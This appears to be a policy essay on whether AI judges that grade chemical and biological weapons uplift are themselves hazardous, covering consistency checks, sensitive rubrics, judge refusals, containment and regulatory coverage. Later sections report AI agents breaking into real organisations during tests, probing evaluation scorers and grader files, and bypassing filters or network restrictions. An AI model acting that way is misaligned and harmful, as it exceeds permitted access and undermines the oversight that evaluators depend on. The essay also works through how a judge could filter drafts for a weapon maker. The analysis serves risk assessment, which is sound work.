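Consistency checks don't require knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as its main example, because engines play far better than any person and nobody can say whether a given evaluation of a position is correct. Even a beginner, though, can see that some positions should get the same evaluation. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board changes nothing, so the evaluation should stay the same.

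Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 such positions. On its scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), rotating or mirroring the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Letting the engine examine eight times as many continuations before evaluating a position made contradictions three to seven times rarer but didn't eliminate them. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

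A judge of protocols has to obey similar rules. If it gives a whole protocol a 70% chance of working, it can't give a necessary step only 50%. If it passes a protocol, it should pass the same protocol with the units converted. With pass-or-fail verdicts on pairs of equivalent answers, exactly one verdict is wrong in every pair where the two differ. If a share v of the pairs differ, the judge's error rate over all these verdicts is at least

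v / 2.

If a judge contradicts itself on 12% of pairs, at least 6% of its verdicts are wrong, but the contradictions don't show which ones.

Later work has applied the idea to language models as judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines Feng and colleagues' swap of answer order with three versions of the rubric, for six conditions. A verdict that reverses under a stricter rubric might be justified, so it is weaker evidence of error than one that reverses after a swap.

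The formula gives a minimum but no maximum, because a judge can make the same mistake every time, such as penalising all heated lysozyme protocols. Consistency checks can therefore justify rejecting a judge but can't certify one. Agreement among several judges has the same weakness. In the two studies of biological data, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 and 0.90, but with verified success at only 0.24 and 0.29. Success was rare, which lowers correlations with it.

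### From the harmless stand-in to the weapon

Laboratory checks use harmless substitutes because nobody may build or release a weapon to find out whether a judge graded the plan for it correctly. The robot in ABC-Bench joined a test fragment supplied with the kit to a standard laboratory plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The novices' virus carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Evaluators can measure a judge's error rates on such material, but they must then assume that the rates also hold for dangerous work.

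People have to judge how closely a stand-in resembles the real thing. Evaluators choose a stand-in because it lacks the properties that make the real thing dangerous, but some of those properties may also affect how hard the work is. The novices' trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* cautions that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what an attacker would need.

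Experts disagree about this last step even when they see the same results. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a virus isn't as simple as putting its genetic material into cells. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Someone who agrees with Imperiale will take a success on a stand-in less seriously than someone who agrees with Jia.

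If a judge can't tell working protocols from useless ones on a harmless stand-in, where its training data are plentiful, evaluators have no reason to trust it on dangerous material. Success on the stand-in is harder to interpret, because that test is easier and the judge could still fail on dangerous material.

Consistency is the only one of these checks that can be applied directly to the weapons-relevant answers, because it needs neither an experiment nor a protocol known to be sound. It is also the only one that can't show that a grade is right. Planting an error in a real attack plan would require a working plan, which would be hazardous to write and which nobody could verify.

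Evaluators of hacking ability can check a judge much more easily. They can put real software with a real weakness on an isolated network, hide a secret string there, and have a program check whether the candidate retrieves it, so they don't need an expert to tell them whether the attack worked. If a judge grades the candidate's plan beforehand, the evaluators can compare the grade with the result and repeat this hundreds of times. Liu and colleagues mention cybersecurity among the fields that already test whether agents complete tasks. The evaluators must still extrapolate from the test to real attacks, since a test network may have no alert defenders and a candidate may reach the string by a shortcut left open by mistake.

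## Whether a judge able to grade weapons uplift is itself a hazard

A judge that passed such checks would be a better grader but also a more worrying model. If it can tell workable weapons-relevant protocols from useless ones where experts can't, it has an ability that someone building a weapon would want. Developers test the candidate model for this kind of ability before release, so perhaps they should test the judge too.

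### What a judge could do for someone building a weapon

The most obvious worry is that someone could get hold of the judge and ask it for the answers, since a judge that grades without an answer key has to supply the knowledge itself.

The judge could also help someone fix a failed answer. A chemist might submit a lysozyme protocol that won't work. If the judge only returns a fail, the chemist learns that something is wrong but not what. If it also explains that the starting buffer is too salty for the enzyme to stick to the column, the chemist knows what to change. The judge in *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, scores separate elements of an answer from 1 to 5, notes what would block someone from carrying it out, and searches the web to see which of its claims are already public. This information would be useful both to an evaluator and to the person who wrote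 the answer.

Even a judge that never explains itself can pick the good draft out of many. Let r be the share of drafts that are right, and let t and f again be the shares of right and wrong ones that the judge passes. Among the drafts it passes, the share that are right is

tr / (tr + f(1 − r)).

If 5% of 1,000 drafts are right, a judge that passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones will pass 45 right drafts and 95 wrong ones, so about 32% of the passed drafts are right. Someone testing drafts in a laboratory would then need about three attempts per success on average, instead of 20 without the judge.

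A lenient judge is a much worse filter. If it passed 40% of the wrong drafts, only 11% of the drafts it passed would be correct. A judge also can't find a correct draft that nobody has written. If one draft in 1,000 is correct, only about 0.9% of the drafts passed by the stricter judge would be correct.

*Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, provides a rough estimate of how much choosing the best of a real model's attempts can improve results. The open-weight model Beam scored an average of 27.9% on a DNA-design task with ten target sequences. Taking the best of its three attempts at each target raises the score to 51.6%, so a perfect chooser would gain 23.7 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, because a jury of models assigned the scores and may have graded some of the "best" attempts too generously.

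Uplift trials usually give participants one model or none, so they don't measure what someone could do with both the candidate model and a good judge.

### Whether a good grader is also a good source

How dangerous a good judge is depends partly on a disputed question, whether a judge can grade only what it could have answered. If so, a good judge can also provide weapons uplift, and evaluators should assess it like any candidate model. If checking is easier than producing, the judge may be poor at generating answers but still useful for filtering them.

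| How the judge grades | As a source | As a critic | As a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works out the answer and compares | Good | Good | Good |
| It recognises right answers it couldn't have produced | Poor | Mixed: it may notice a fault without knowing the remedy | Good |
| It compares the answer with an expert's key | Poor without the key | About as detailed as the key | Good with the key, poor without it |

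Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 contains evidence on both sides. Specialists who tested the model for Anthropic, mostly using an earlier version without its safeguards, found it good at ranking options while balancing several properties and at predicting biological and physical outcomes. It was weak at open-ended invention and rarely proposed anything they considered new. External testers also noted that it often detected a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. This is a serious fault when writing a plan, but grading one only requires reporting the flaw. On these findings, Mythos 5 seems better suited to grading plans than to writing them.

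The model's other weaknesses would also affect its grading. It gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions and missed how errors compound over a long programme. In chemistry, it stated derived figures with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or invented them.

One of Anthropic's tests, the virus-shell task that Opus 5 also took, measured filtering fairly directly. Models estimated how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants was to assemble, and their estimates were compared with laboratory results. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models tested in every condition. Anthropic notes that such predictions could be used as a filter to raise the share of experiments that succeed, though it calls the test a necessary but insufficient indicator. A written plan can also fail in many more ways than a short change to a protein.

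Mythos 5 isn't a poor source either, at least within published knowledge. Six teams used the model in an exercise on protecting rice from a hypothetical fungus. Three teams included plant-disease specialists, and three had only general biologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests the model supplied much of what the generalists lacked.

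Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and places it below CB-2, but says the CB-2 judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It thinks the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

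One reason given for placing the model below CB-2 was that, where it went beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. A judge able to grade such ideas would do this for them. Under Anthropic's definition of CB-2, a model would have to make the work possible without the specialists, and that work includes verification and validation. A developer that claims its model can reliably grade novel designs that experts can't is therefore close to claiming that the model replaces some of the scarce expertise. The two claims aren't identical, because judging a design on paper is only part of validating it, but a developer that made the first could hardly treat the second as remote.

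In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model, Mythos 5.1, and said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

### Sensitive rubrics and graded transcripts

A complete rubric for a weapons-relevant task would list everything a working plan needs, so the rubric itself would be a hazard regardless of what the judge knows. Reflection dealt with this problem in a small trial that involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without a science or engineering background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a pandemic virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

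Nemesys Insights, the firm that worked with Amazon on the large human-graded study, built the rubric with two outside specialists. A human specialist applied the rubric, which has 14 weighted pass/fail indicators that make up 80% of the score. The rest depends on how far a plan gets through the sequence of stages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the designers left out several key indicators to keep the rubric from being an information hazard.

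Leaving items out of the rubric is a sensible precaution, but it makes the rubric less informative. A plan can earn full marks without the omitted items unless the grader checks for them from memory. In this trial the loss was probably small, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. With a candidate near expert level, the omitted items could be what separates a working plan from one that narrowly fails. Evaluators could keep those items in a second, restricted rubric and have a vetted specialist apply it only to plans that do well on the first.

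Graded transcripts may be more sensitive than the rubric. They contain many attempts at the task, and the grades show a reader which ones to trust. Someone could also use them to train another model. Biosecurity researchers already restrict much less sensitive material. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) publishes two of its 107 biology tasks and keeps the full set under restricted access. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological topics by risk and would require in-depth vetting even for biosecurity specialists who want to test how much knowledge of the most dangerous topics a model retains.

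Secrecy makes it harder to check the judge. Reviewers need both sets of reasons to settle a disagreement between a judge and an expert, but a would-be weapon maker could use the reasons for a low grade to improve the plan. Gupta and colleagues' graders avoided this risk by not recording which steps were wrong, which left later reviewers nothing to check. A better compromise is for the judge to record its reasons where only a few vetted reviewers can read them, while everyone else sees only the grade. The evaluators would also have to limit who can submit drafts, because anyone who can change one detail at a time and see how the score changes can work out parts of the rubric.

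### When the judge refuses to grade

Public models' safeguards against discussing dangerous material can also stop them from grading it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports that a Claude judge declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the candidate had answered. The average for that category then covered only four questions, without any indication that it had changed. The paper recommends recording the judge's refusals for each item.

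*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested how models respond to harmful requests in English and Somali, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The judge's safety layer declined 34 of 800 items (4.25%), so a native speaker among the researchers labelled them instead. The speaker marked half of the 34 as "unclear", so human labelling didn't fully solve the problem.

Refusals are much more common in biology. In one part of their study, Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether tasks were acceptable, without performing them. With GPT-5.5 in one software setup, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, all adapted from published research, before the model could judge them. The model itself judged that another 20% should be refused. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond mainly to surface wording, such as the names of hazards. A finished answer to a weapons-relevant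 question would probably contain more of that wording than the requests these models judged.

A judge can also fail without any sign of refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biological research prompts, one judge labelled 58.1% of the responses it saw "non-responsive", but when the researchers read the affected responses, they found long technical answers. They attribute the labels to a failure of the judge. Nothing suggests a safety filter was involved, though one would have a similar effect on an uncorrected score.

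Refusals distort scores most when they depend on the answer. Suppose 30 of a candidate's 100 answers are right, and the judge refuses to grade 15 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, because the right ones contain more alarming detail. An evaluator who averages over the remaining 80 gets 19% instead of 30%. More capable candidates would trigger more refusals, so measured scores might even fall as candidates became more dangerous.

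Some products replace the judge with another model instead of refusing to answer. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with filters for biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers and the app notifies the user. Developers using the API get a refusal by default but can opt in to the same replacement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that trigger the filters "sometimes comically" broad. An evaluator who used Fable 5 with replacement switched on could get grades from two models, with the older one grading the most sensitive answers. The response records the switch, so the evaluator can check for it.

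Evaluators who can't use a public model can ask for vetted access, pay experts, or use an open-weight model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models, whose refusal rates on dangerous biology questions range from under 10% to almost 100%. No open-weight model refused nearly as often as the strictest. Reflection used three open-weight models as its jury for several biology tests, though it doesn't give refusals as the reason.

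A developer could also use its own model, with the safeguards off, as the judge. Anthropic already uses such versions as candidates, though none of these studies reports using one as a judge. Developers have a strong reason to do so, because they are unlikely to send their most sensitive transcripts to a competitor, and their own public models may decline to read them.

### Already assessed, weaker, or narrow

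Developers have already assessed many of the models used as judges. One is Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the microscopy work in BIABench. In its system card, Anthropic considers the model's uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons to be limited, though it isn't certain. Testing the model again because it has become a grader might seem wasteful.

The earlier assessment settles much of the question, but the model's ability and the risk it poses are separate findings. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from its CB-1 models low because of protections that include real-time filters and access controls. With the safeguards off, the judge has the same ability but no filters, so the finding about risk no longer applies. The assessors also tested the model as an assistant, not as a judge with a specialist's answer key and a stack of graded transcripts.

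An open-weight judge is easier to defend. Reflection's jurors were Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, so using them in a laboratory gives an attacker nothing new. The rubric and the transcripts are then the only added hazard. (All three jurors were also among the models that Reflection compared with Beam, which is awkward for the grading but not for security.)

A judge weaker than the candidate model is a poorer source of answers, but it may still be useful as a filter. If 5% of drafts are right, and the judge passes all of those but only half the wrong ones, nearly 10% of the drafts it passes will be right. More importantly, evaluators want model judges to grade answers that experts can't, and for that they will want the strongest judge available. The argument that a judge is safe because it is weaker than the candidate therefore applies to the cheap models that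 grade routine work, but not to the judge that would raise the limit set by human experts.

The case for exempting a narrow grader is stronger. With a human-written answer key, even a small model could grade finance questions it had answered wrongly, and RAND had some success with GPT-4.1 and a plain rubric. Without the key, such a grader would be of little use to a weapon maker. Marshall and colleagues suggest that developers exclude the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data. A judge trained that way would be safer still, but it would depend entirely on its answer key for the topics that matter most.

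Evaluators can test whether a grader is this narrow. They can remove the key, give the grader the same tasks as the candidate, and ask it to improve failed drafts and choose between drafts. If it does badly at all three, they can protect the key and treat the model as ordinary. They should repeat the test if they later train the grader on graded answers, since the model may retain some of the content. Harmless stand-ins, such as those Persaud and colleagues used, reduce the hazard further because neither the rubric nor the transcripts then have to describe a weapon.

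### What "inside the laboratory" is worth

An internal judge has no public users, which removes the most common route to misuse, but it can still leak. In June, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic didn't believe such states were prioritizing this.

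How much this matters depends on who would use the judge. A small group with basic training probably couldn't steal a frontier model. A state weapons programme might, and it would have the scientists to generate many drafts and the laboratories to test the drafts the judge passed. Keeping a judge internal therefore protects better against the people CB-1 covers than against the well-resourced teams CB-2 covers.

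Models can also reach outside systems by themselves. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

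These were hacking tests, and the agents had tools for breaking into computers. A judge that reads text and returns a grade needs no tools or network connection, so it should be much easier to contain. The incidents are better evidence about where to keep a judge than about how a judge would behave. Isolation failed at two leading developers that had relied on it, and in one case the candidates appear to have been after the scorer. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a mild version of this. During a DNA-design task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, and found nothing useful. Evaluators should keep the judge and its rubric on a separate system that the candidate can't reach.

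Everyday use seems less risky. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found occasional attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model made these attempts while trying to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a judge grading 10,000 answers would make less than one such attempt on average, but grading is different work, so the rate may not apply.

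Judges that search outside sources are harder to contain. The judge in *SciHazard* searches the live web to check whether a claim is public, which sends queries about a hazardous answer to an outside service. An offline copy of the literature would avoid that but would miss recent work.

### Who grades the test of the judge

To learn whether a judge could help someone build a weapon, evaluators would have to ask it weapons-relevant questions and grade its answers. If experts can't grade those answers, a second judge has to, and then someone has to assess the second judge.

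In practice, developers' checks end with a few specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it finds that most of the determination depends on subjective assessments that may involve fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. Ending with human judgment is reasonable, but the limits of these experts are the reason a model judge was attractive. The review recommends letting outsiders see the unpublished evidence. That would reveal weak reasoning or selective reporting, but it wouldn't help if the outside specialists had the same gaps in their knowledge.

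Evaluators don't need a second judge to measure the judge's value as a filter, because laboratory checks on harmless protocols give t and f directly. They could also measure its value as a critic by giving novices failed drafts of a harmless protocol, some with the judge's comments and some without, and having technicians carry out the revised versions. Results from harmless material might not hold for dangerous material, but a second judge wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

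A judge's value as a source of weapons information is hard to measure mainly when the judge is strong. If a judge fails basic questions with well-established answers, nobody needs to grade it on hard ones. Evaluators would need another judge to grade it only if it did so well that experts couldn't follow its answers, and they could then assume it is hazardous. Anthropic already does something similar with its CB-1 threshold. It says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5 passes that threshold, so it treats the model as having passed and applies the protections. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the exact answer matters less once those protections are in place.

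The rule for judges could be to presume that any model that grades answers well at a given level has that level's dangerous capabilities, until a test without the answer key shows otherwise. This would overstate the danger of some models that can recognise good answers but are poor at producing them. It would also be burdensome near CB-2, where Anthropic says its defences against theft by states are still under development. But it would let the chain of judges stop at the first one.

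### Whether existing frameworks cover an internal grader

Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do, whatever its use, and its periodic Risk Reports cover all its models at the time of publication. Its framework therefore covers a judge built on one of its frontier models. The company also tests for CB-1 on a version without safeguards, so the results on ability apply to a judge run without them. However, it publishes system cards with major releases, and its policy requires a new public analysis only for a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A judge used only inside the company and no more capable than its other models would get no analysis of its own. That is reasonable for assessing ability, but people outside the company would not learn who can use the judge or read its answer keys.

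Other developers' definitions fit an internal judge less well. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines two thresholds, one for the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and one for the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. An internal judge contributes to either only if the judge or its output leaks. Reflection asks whether a model materially changes the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It designed that comparison for public releases, and by that measure a jury of already public models adds nothing.

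The EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic does this through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. These duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The code therefore probably covers a safeguards-off version of a released frontier model, at least as part of the developer's assessment of the released one. A small, single-purpose grader may not count as a general-purpose model.

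California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic's framework also covers, is more direct because it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, and grading is an internal use. Neither regime seems to have specific rules for answer keys or graded transcripts. Both are written for developers, so an outside evaluator that runs a downloaded judge with a detailed rubric may have no comparable duty to assess the two together.
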